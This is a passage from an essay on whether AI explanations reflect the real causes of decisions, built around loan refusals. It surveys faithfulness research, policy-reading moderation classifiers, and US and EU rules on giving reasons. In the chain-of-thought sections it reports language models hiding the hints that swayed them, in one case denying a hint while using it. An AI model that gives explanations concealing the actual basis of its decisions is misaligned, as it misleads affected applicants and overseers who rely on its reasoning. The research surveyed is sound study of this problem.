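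If a model writes its reason first, which researchers call a chain of thought, the reason becomes part of the input for the verdict and can influence it. The reason still may not determine the verdict, because the model may settle on an answer before it finishes writing. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research on models' internal activity that found this happening. Ines's postcode could also affect both the reason and the verdict, leading the model to write harshly about her debt and then refuse her.

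Researchers can test whether a model's verdict depends on its written reasoning by changing that reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Anthropic's Claude models that cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If the verdict stays the same regardless of what the reasoning contains, the verdict didn't depend on it. A change in the verdict shows that the reasoning had an effect, but the reasoning may still leave out something else that influenced the verdict, such as a postcode.

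### Adding a cue

A researcher can test for such omissions by asking the model the same question with and without a cue that favours one answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). At the bank, the cue might be a note that the branch manager thinks Ines should be refused. If the note changes the decision but the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation has left out something that affected the decision.

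Turpin and colleagues gave language models cues, such as sample questions whose answers followed a pattern in their position. *Lie to Me* reports that these cues systematically influenced the models, even though the models' explanations never mentioned the cues.

In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied the test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which produce long chains of thought before they answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports that both often failed to mention the hints that had influenced them, acknowledging some kinds as little as 25% of the time. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), some reasoning models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" and then used the hint. Another study found reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but *Lie to Me* notes that the study used only one kind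 of hint.

Cues still change newer models' answers. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with cues such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. On two-option knowledge questions, one set of six cues changed 35% of its answers on average, and another set changed 16%.

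A model could pass the original test by always claiming that the cue had influenced it. Hase and Potts therefore have a second model read the reasoning and judge whether the cue made a difference, and they score its judgements by:

- score = √(share of influenced answers it identifies × share of uninfluenced answers it clears)

If the second model identifies 64% of influenced answers and correctly labels 81% of the others as uninfluenced, the score is √(0.64 × 0.81) = 0.72. If the reasoning always attributes the answer to the cue, the second model labels none of the uninfluenced answers correctly, so the score is zero.

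The test will become less useful if better models stop responding to cues, because there will be few changed answers to examine. It also covers only the cue the researcher added, so an explanation that mentions the branch manager could still leave out the postcode. A language model can also give different answers to identical inputs, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, so a single changed answer may have nothing to do with the cue.

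### Predicting altered cases

Chen and colleagues proposed a test that needs no cue. If an explanation shows how a model decides, a reader should be able to use it to predict the model's decisions in other cases. In their example, GPT-4 answers that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca, because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answers that it isn't.

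For each explanation, language models wrote up to ten related questions. Readers then used the explanation to predict the model's answer to each question, skipping any that the explanation didn't settle.

- precision = predictions that match the model's answers / all predictions made

This is close to Dasgupta and colleagues' sufficiency, because it covers every case to which a reader thinks the explanation applies. The table shows the results for two tasks. In the second, GPT-4 made the predictions instead of human readers.

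| Task | Model | Reason first | Verdict first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | GPT-3.5 | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| Yes-or-no questions | GPT-4 | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Choosing the better of two replies | GPT-3.5 | 86.3% | 85.2% |
| Choosing the better of two replies | GPT-4 | 93.0% | 91.5% |

Whether the model gave its reasons before or after its answer made no clear difference, although Chen and colleagues had expected reasons written first to be more informative. Precision also had almost no correlation with how plausible people found an explanation, so Ines couldn't judge her explanation by whether it sounded sensible. The test can still detect bad explanations. When the model had to defend an answer it had not chosen, precision was 38.2%, compared with 83.4% for its normal explanations on the same questions.

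These figures don't show how much the explanations helped, because a reader might have guessed many of the answers anyway. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore compared predictions made with and without the explanation:

- gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a reader is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

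Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on two-way decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease. The altered cases came from the same datasets and differed from the original in at most two features. Five language models acted as readers and made predictions for 7,000 pairs of cases. Every model's explanations improved these predictions, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. The average gain was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas.

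Between about 6% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, even though the principle it had stated didn't depend on anyone's sex.

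Random variation explains some of the wrong predictions, but not most of them. Because Qwen3-32B's answers vary, a reader who knew its most likely answer to every question would have had a gain of only 77.8%. The model's explanations produced a gain of 35.6%.

Hong and Roth (2026) found in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* that people benefit from such explanations too, and that it hardly mattered whether the explanations came before or after the verdict. For the weaker of two language models acting as readers, explanations written after the verdict improved accuracy by 31.5 percentage points, and those written before it by 30.2.

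Ines can't tell from an average gain whether her own explanation is one of the misleading ones. To find out, the bank would have to change her file and run it again, several times for each version. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of experiment. In one example, the model Gemma 3 misdescribed the range of a computer function in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", although the function could return numbers larger than "max". When the automated system renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma 3 made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts.

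### Classifiers that read a written policy

A bank could also give its lending rule to a language model and ask it to apply the rule to each file. In October 2025, OpenAI released two models designed to apply rules about online content in this way. A developer supplies a written policy along with the text to classify, and the model reasons about the policy before it gives a label. The developer can change the policy by editing the document, whereas a classifier trained only on labelled examples would need new labels and more training.

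A written policy seems to restore the explicit boundary that a neural network lacks, since everyone can read the policy. But the model's weights still determine how it applies the policy, so its actual boundary may differ from the written one.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the models applied several policies to each text at once. The 120b model got every label right for 46.3% of texts, the 20b model for 43.6%, and the much larger GPT-5 reasoning model for 43.2%. OpenAI warns that the written reasoning can contain language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given.

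Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *SafePyramid*. They wrote 3,000 policies with about 20 rules each, and models had to name exactly which rules a conversation broke. GPT-5.5, the best model they tested, succeeded in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when some rules created exceptions or extra conditions for others, and 12.9% when the policy also used invented concepts.

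These percentages understate how well the models apply single rules. A model that judged each of 20 rules correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole set right only 54% of the time. The fall to 12.9% is more worrying, because the rules kept the same structure. The invented concepts may have been harder to follow, but the fall is also consistent with the models relying partly on familiar ideas about safety instead of the policy they were reading.

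Other tests had similar results. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found that models that check images often recognise risky content without reliably following a changed policy. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, a safety model with its own list of harms performed poorly on posts from the social network Bluesky. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged posts that break the rules with the share of violations caught, was 0.14. Giving it Bluesky's policy raised the score to 0.24, but the general-purpose model it was built from scored 0.44 with the same policy.

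In the same study, Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60 on a random sample of posts when given the full written policy and 0.59 when given examples of earlier decisions. Most of the open models did better with the policy than with the examples.

Training on labelled examples can still produce a more accurate classifier than giving a model a policy to read. OpenAI says that tens of thousands of good labels can give better results than its policy-reading models. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that reads no policy and rates content for 14 kinds of harm. It scored 88.8% on users' requests and 89.0% on assistants' replies, more than ten points above OpenAI's policy-reading models. The comparison used the developer's own benchmark and policy, which gave the classifier an advantage. Many of its training labels came from language models that had applied that policy,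 so it learned the rules indirectly.

Iris's scores also make it easier to adjust how cautious it is. When each system could flag at most 5% of harmless requests, Iris caught 78.6% of harmful ones and the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash caught 46.6%, although the two were almost equal at their normal settings. Models that reason about a policy tend to give scores near 0 or 1, which makes it harder to pick out the doubtful cases. But Iris gives no reasons, and someone whose message it flags learns only the category.

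### The same policy, different decisions

A written policy doesn't guarantee consistent decisions either. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) warns that changing a policy's format can change decisions on individual posts while overall accuracy stays the same. However, adding detail to Bluesky's policy rarely changed two models' decisions.

An auditor can also keep the policy fixed and reword the case. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) does this by paraphrasing a text and checking whether all the paraphrases receive the same label. It then uses the paraphrases to train models to be more consistent. For the bank, an equivalent test would describe Ines's income and debt in several ways.

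Models can also apply the same instruction very differently. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) gave several models the same instruction to flag unsafe content. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful ones. These are small, older models, but GPT-5.4-mini still missed 19% of harmful items and flagged 10% of harmless ones.

In the Bluesky study, models also cited the rules that supported their decisions. Two of them cited the rules with similar frequency when they agreed about a post (rank correlation 0.82), but less so when they disagreed (0.58). They may have reached different decisions because they relied on different rules, or each may have chosen rules to suit a decision it had already made. Changing or deleting a cited rule would help distinguish these explanations.

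### From one conversation to the next

Suppose the language model's stated reason for refusing Ines is that her debt is too high for her income, and the bank gives it Tomas's file a week later. The model normally has no record of that reason, because its weights haven't changed and her conversation is not part of its new input. If it refuses Tomas for the same reason, it does so because the same weights processed a similar file, not because the reason it gave Ines committed it to anything.

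The prediction tests measure this kind of regularity by checking whether a stated reason fits the model's other decisions. But what GPT-5.2 wrote about not taking active measures could not affect its decision when it was given the altered dilemma separately. Peters's recruiter, by contrast, remembers what she said and expects criticism if she departs from it, and others can hold Brandom's speakers to their commitments.

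Within a conversation, an earlier reason stays in the input and can influence a later decision. The bank could extend this by storing the model's past decisions and reasons and including the relevant ones with each new file. The Bluesky study did something similar with past decisions, but this made the open model Gemma 4 about 6.5 times slower than having it read the full policy. The bank would also have to choose which old cases to include and check whether the model followed them.

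### Training explanations to match decisions

Training changes the weights, so its effects do carry over to later conversations. Hase and Potts used it to make a model's reasoning match its decisions:

1. The model answers a question with and without a cue.
2. A second model reads the reasoning from the first version and predicts the answer to the other.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning, for example to say that the cue influenced it.
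4. Training makes reasoning that leads to correct predictions more likely, and reasoning that misleads the second model less likely.

On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, this raised gpt-oss-120b's score on the cue test by 35 points. When the altered questions were more general, prediction accuracy rose by only 2 points. The improvement also did not extend to cues against an answer rather than for one. The model had learned to report certain influences but had not become much better at explaining its decisions in general.

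Training of this kind changes the explanation to fit the decision. Hase and Potts point out that the trained model may defer to the supposed Stanford professor as much as before. Peters's recruiter instead changes her later decisions to fit the reason she gave. An honest report would still help Ines, because if the model wrote that it had refused her because of the branch manager's note, she could object to the note, and the bank could remove such notes from its files.

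Karvonen and colleagues had broader success with a more limited task. They trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular change to the input would change their behaviour. The models improved on inputs from a new source and on a cue test they had not been trained on. Training them to write open-ended explanations had weaker, mixed results. The yes-or-no answers are less useful to a bank than good open-ended explanations would be, because a bank that wants to know whether a smaller debt would change Ines's result can run her file again with the smaller debt.

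### Sarkar's objection

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that the explanations a language model gives for its output don't explain how the model works. When someone asks for an explanation, the model generates more text in the same way as before, without inspecting the weights or internal activity that led to the first output. Asking for the answer and explanation together may change both, but in Sarkar's view it doesn't connect the explanation to the mechanism. He calls these explanations "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they are supposed to explain.

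Sarkar gives the example of lawyers in New York who submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check by asking ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it said they were. Sarkar recommends that a system warn users that it cannot explain its own behaviour, and then offer arguments for and against its output. He accepts that people don't explain themselves by describing their brains either, and that such arguments can help users think critically.

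The best evidence that a model's explanation of itself is more than plausible text about the case comes from an experiment by Mayne and colleagues. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, which should have been just as useful if both were only plausible text. The models' own explanations gave larger gains in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, even when the other model was stronger. Some of this advantage may come from written reasoning that only the original model could see, but the Gemma 3 models produce no such reasoning and still had an advantage of 1.7 points.

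This suggests that the explanations contain a little information about the particular model, which Sarkar's argument rules out. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with those from other models, so almost nine tenths of the benefit didn't depend on which model wrote the explanation. The advantage also doesn't require a model to observe its own workings. The same weights produce both the decision and the explanation, so a model whose decisions depend heavily on debt may also tend to write about debt.

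Sarkar's distinction between a language model's stated reasons and genuine explanations is less sharp than he suggests. He counts LIME and SHAP as genuine because they have a real connection to the model's behaviour, but both can work entirely from inputs and outputs. Looking inside a model doesn't necessarily improve predictions of its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave a language model three tools for reading another model's internal activity, and none helped it predict the effects of altered inputs better than reading the conversation alone did. If the bank reruns Ines's file with different debts and the decisions change as the stated reason implies, that reason has the same kind of support as a LIME weight, whatever process produced it.

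## Is a good justification enough if it is not why the model decided?

Even a bank that tests its model's stated reasons may never be sure why the model refused Ines. It could stop looking for the reason and argue that refusing her was right. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) recommend this approach in *Justifiability and AI*. They hold that people can trust a model nobody can explain, provided it is reliable and someone can justify its decisions.

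### Promising less than an explanation

Babic and colleagues think that someone who offers an explanation promises a motivating reason, whereas someone who offers a justification promises only a normative one. They think tools such as LIME and SHAP can't supply motivating reasons. When a lender refuses Steve, for example, the weights LIME gives him belong to LIME's own simple formula, not to the lender's model. Their view builds on *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (Babic and Cohen, 2023), which describes such explanations as "insincere-by-design" and recommends simple models that people can read. Babic and colleagues still prefer readable models for critical decisions, but think these often can't replace large models that work with images or text.

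Their verdict on explanations is too broad. If a lender reruns Steve's file with a smaller debt and the decision changes, his debt was a reason in Baum and colleagues' functional sense.

Babic and colleagues point to paracetamol to show that trust doesn't require understanding. People have relied on it for decades, although researchers still don't fully know how it relieves pain. Trials and regulators make that trust reasonable. The comparison is weaker for loans, because a trial shows whether patients got better, but a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

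Babic and Cohen also compare justification with an appeal. An appeal court asks whether a trial judge's written reasons are sound, not whether the judge, say a former prosecutor, really decided out of sympathy for the police. But the trial judge at least wrote the reasons that the appeal court reads. American courts are also stricter with government agencies. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), which Babic and Cohen cite, the Supreme Court ruled that a court may uphold an agency's action only on grounds the agency relied on when it acted, so the agency can't save a decision with a better argument that its lawyers found later.

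### Justifying a result or a procedure

Suppose a system puts Tom, who needs a kidney, low in the queue for a transplant. To justify his place, Babic and colleagues would compare his need, his chance of a successful operation and the years of healthy life he could expect with those of other patients. Society may also insist that race play no part in the decision, whatever the consequences. Babic and colleagues don't say how to balance these considerations, but they want people to do it, because data on what most people approve of can't establish what is right.

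A justification can defend the result, the procedure, or both. In an extreme version of the example, the queue contains 50 White patients in their fifties who are in poor health and 50 Black patients in their twenties who are in good health, and the White patients get all the first 50 places. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this result, unless chance had decided every place. But a fair lottery would put all the White patients first only about once in 10²⁹ draws, so the result would be overwhelming evidence that the places were not decided by chance.

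A justification may also need to hold up over time. Suppose a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as White ones. The policy may still be justified if White patients really are sicker, but perhaps not if the hospital's tests miss illness in Black patients. Switching halfway to treating the poorest patients first might even out the totals for the two groups, but the hospital would then have to justify the switch.

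Babic and colleagues think a justification is particularly important when a decision distributes something scarce, such as medical care. They don't expect one for every trade a stock-trading program makes. For decisions between these extremes, people could apply for a justification, much as they apply for an appeal.

### A sound refusal with a bad cause

Suppose a bank's classifier refuses everyone who drives a red car and approves everyone else. Pavel earns 30,000 euros, owes 20,000 and drives a red car. Under the written rule he would need an income of 60,000, so there is a good normative reason to refuse him. But the classifier refused him because he drives a red car, without using his income or debt.

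Babic and colleagues can reply that they also require reliability, which a classifier based on car colour would lack. That reply fails if colour happens to correlate with debt. Suppose 100 of 200 applicants drive red cars, and the classifier refuses all of them and accepts the rest. If 95 of the red-car drivers fail the written rule and 95 of the other applicants meet it, the classifier matches the rule for 190 of the 200 applicants, and the bank can defend 95 of its 100 refusals by citing real debts.

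Ruth is one of the five red-car drivers who meet the rule. She is clearly wronged, since the bank refused her a loan and nothing about her finances justifies the refusal. Pavel didn't lose a loan he should have had. He can point to Oskar, who has the same income and debt but drives a silver car and got the loan. However, the bank could remove that inconsistency by refusing Oskar too. Taylor also recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes. A review of outcomes could find the wrong decisions about Ruth and Oskar, but it would count Pavel's refusal as correct.

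Pavel has a stronger complaint about what the bank tells him. If its letter says that it refused him because of his debts, he may spend two years paying them off, apply again, and be refused because of his car. "Your debts are too large for this loan" would be true, but he would probably read it as the cause of the refusal and make the same mistake. Babic and colleagues accept that a misleading account is a worse justification, so they could require the bank to tell him that his debts didn't produce the decision, which it can only do after finding out what did.

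Pavel would have been wronged if the classifier had used his race instead of his car, even if the letter was honest. Babic and colleagues' own rule that race must never enter the decision raises the same difficulty, because showing that Tom's place is fair doesn't show that his race played no part in the decision.

The best answer from Babic and colleagues is that nobody could justify a procedure that sorts borrowers by the colour of their cars. They give a similar example, in which a transparent and otherwise fair algorithm for allocating organs reduces a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding an algorithm doesn't always create trust. But people would lose trust in this algorithm because they had learned what it relied on, and until then their trust would have been misplaced. Babic and colleagues also accept that evidence of a bribe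 would matter to an appeal court, however good the judge's written reasons were.

An auditor could show that the bank's classifier relies on car colour by changing the colour in a few files and checking whether the decisions change. She would not need LIME or any theory of motives, though she would have to think of testing car colour. A good justification can settle whether Pavel should get this loan, but to trust the classifier with the next applicant, we also need evidence about what it relies on.

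### What an American lender must write

American law would require the bank to mention Pavel's car. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, obliges lenders to give the specific principal reasons for a refusal. The official interpretation from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires those reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender must name the real factor even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan, and the comment gives "age of automobile" as an example. A letter that cited Pavel's debts instead of his car would break this rule, even though his debts are a good ground for refusing him.

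When people make the decision, the reasons must likewise come from what the loan officer actually reviewed. If an applicant fails at the scoring stage, the lender must give reasons from the score and can't substitute an officer's better argument.

The rule requires little else. A letter can list "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's residence was too short. According to the comment, no fixed number of reasons is required, but more than four are unlikely to help.

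Lenders can find these reasons easily if they use a scorecard, which gives points for each factor and adds them up. Suppose a lender requires 200 points and refuses Dana, who has 129. The comment describes two acceptable ways to choose her reasons. The lender can pick the factors on which she scored furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants.

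| Factor | Dana's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 25 | 50 | 25 | 55 | 30 |
| Income | 40 | 52 | 12 | 65 | 25 |
| Missed payments | 45 | 48 | 3 | 66 | 21 |
| Age of automobile | 4 | 22 | 18 | 20 | 16 |
| Years at address | 15 | 30 | 15 | 28 | 13 |
| Total | 129 | 202 | 73 | 234 | 105 |

If the letter gives three reasons, both methods select debt, but the first adds age of automobile and years at address, while the second adds income and missed payments. Both letters would be lawful, and both would name factors that the lender scored. For a scorecard that adds points, the shortfalls are SHAP values with the sign reversed, and the two methods differ only in their comparison group.

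Dana can't learn from either letter how to get the loan. If she raised her debt score to 50, the average for people who barely passed, she would still have only 154 points, too few to pass.

A neural network has no column of points for each factor, so the lender needs another way to identify the principal reasons. The comment allows any method whose results are substantially similar to those of the two it describes, and it makes no exception for complicated models. Explanation methods can fail this standard. SHAP gave a value of zero to the insurance plan that alone determined Lena's price band. A lender whose tool made the same kind of omission would leave out a principal reason, which the comment forbids.

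### American rules in late 2026

Regulators have withdrawn much of their advice about the duty to give reasons, but the duty itself remains. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two circulars on refusal notices, one about complex algorithms and the other about the use of sample forms, that the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the agency withdrew 67 documents that day because it no longer wanted to issue guidance in general, and it didn't question their content in its notice.

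The agency then changed Regulation B itself, effective 21 July 2026. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, lists three main changes, none of them to the duty to give reasons. One abolishes the "effects test", under which people could challenge a neutral criterion because it disproportionately harmed a protected group. If red cars were more common among one ethnic group, Pavel's letter would still have to mention his car, but he could no longer use the regulation to challenge the criterion's effect on that group. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that two organisations sued over the changes on 29 October.

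On 4 November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI. The title comes from the agency's current term for AI. The framework covers credit decisions but sets no supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The campaign group Better Markets objects that it fails to address the fair-lending risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons, as NJTODAY.NEWS reports in *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

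From 1 January 2027, Colorado will also require banks to tell customers when they use AI in decisions that affect them, show them all the data the AI used to refuse a loan, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). The new rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A list of the data would show Ines that a clerk had typed 15 instead of 5. Pavel would see his car on the list, but if his income and debts were there too, he couldn't tell which of them mattered.

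### What European law asks for

The Court of Justice of the European Union also rejects a justification that had no part in the decision. In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the case about the ten-euro phone contract, it held that Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a description of the procedure "actually applied". This rules out a letter that gives Pavel's debts as the basis of a decision about his car.

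According to the Court's press release, quoted by SmarterArticles, the explanation must enable people "to understand and challenge the automated decision". The Court suggested that a company could give a kind of counterfactual explanation by telling people how far different data would have changed the result. In Pavel's case, this would work only if the bank tried a different car, since no change to his debt would change the result.

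A company can't withhold an explanation by calling its model a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The EU Court of Justice had already held in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role. A scoring company can therefore owe an explanation even though the lender sends the refusal.

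The GDPR right covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The consumer credit directive, which now applies, protects applicants whenever the lender's assessment involves automated processing. They can also ask for human intervention, give their own view and request a review. If a reviewer looked at Pavel's file and refused him again because of his debts, the bank could truthfully give the debts as the reason for the new decision, because the reviewer had relied on them.

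Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a decision that seriously affects them rests on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness but not those that detect fraud. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This wording is less strict about causes than the Court's, because a bank could describe the classifier's role in general terms and list Pavel's debts among the "main elements". Under the Act as adopted, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, on which the scope of Article 86 depends. Refused borrowers therefore have a firmer basis for demanding an explanation in the GDPR and the credit directive.

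### Do explanations do the work of legal reasons?

These laws rest on the assumption that explaining a machine's decision serves the same purposes as giving reasons elsewhere in law. Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023) dispute this in *Lost in Translation*, which expands the argument they made in *The Case Against Explainability*. They identify four purposes of giving reasons in law: improving decisions, helping people challenge them, respecting people as rational agents, and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. They argue that explanation tools fail at the first three and do well at the fourth, which they consider dangerous.

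Having to write down reasons improves a judge's decisions because it exposes gaps in the argument, and an unsound judgment may "not write itself". A classifier doesn't go through this when a program explains its output. Babic and colleagues reply that the pause to "stop and think" can benefit society instead of the machine, since people can reconsider a policy once they see its reasons and results. The American rule could work this way at Pavel's bank, where an employee who had to send 100 letters citing car colour would probably ask why the classifier used it. *The Case Against Explainability* predicts that this effect will be small but offers no measurements.

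Reasons also help people decide whether an appeal is worth the money, and what to argue if they make one. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues doubt that explanation tools can do this, because the tools give experts only clues about a model, and a chart of SHAP values means little to most applicants. This criticism of the charts is fair, but it doesn't apply to every explanation. Ines needs no training to see that the bank has recorded the wrong debt, and Dana's lender can read its reasons directly from the scorecard.

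An official who gives someone reasons treats that person as able to assess an argument and object to it. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues question whether a machine's explanation can show that respect. But the bank sends the letter, and it can owe its applicants respect. Babic and colleagues think that giving someone a morally sensible account of a refusal can affirm their dignity even if it doesn't help them change the result. Still, it would be hard to call this respectful if the bank knew that Pavel would mistake the account for the cause of the refusal.

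The fourth purpose is risky because an explanation may win trust that the system doesn't deserve. *The Case Against Explainability* cites research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification, and warns that language models can write convincing explanations for wrong answers. It admits that it offers no alternative. Babic and colleagues also reject justifications that merely pacify people, but their proposal is at least as open to this abuse, because a justification makes no claim about the model and so can't be tested against it the way a false explanation can. A bank could write a persuasive defence of its decision to refuse Pavel without discovering that its classifier sorts people by the colour of their cars.
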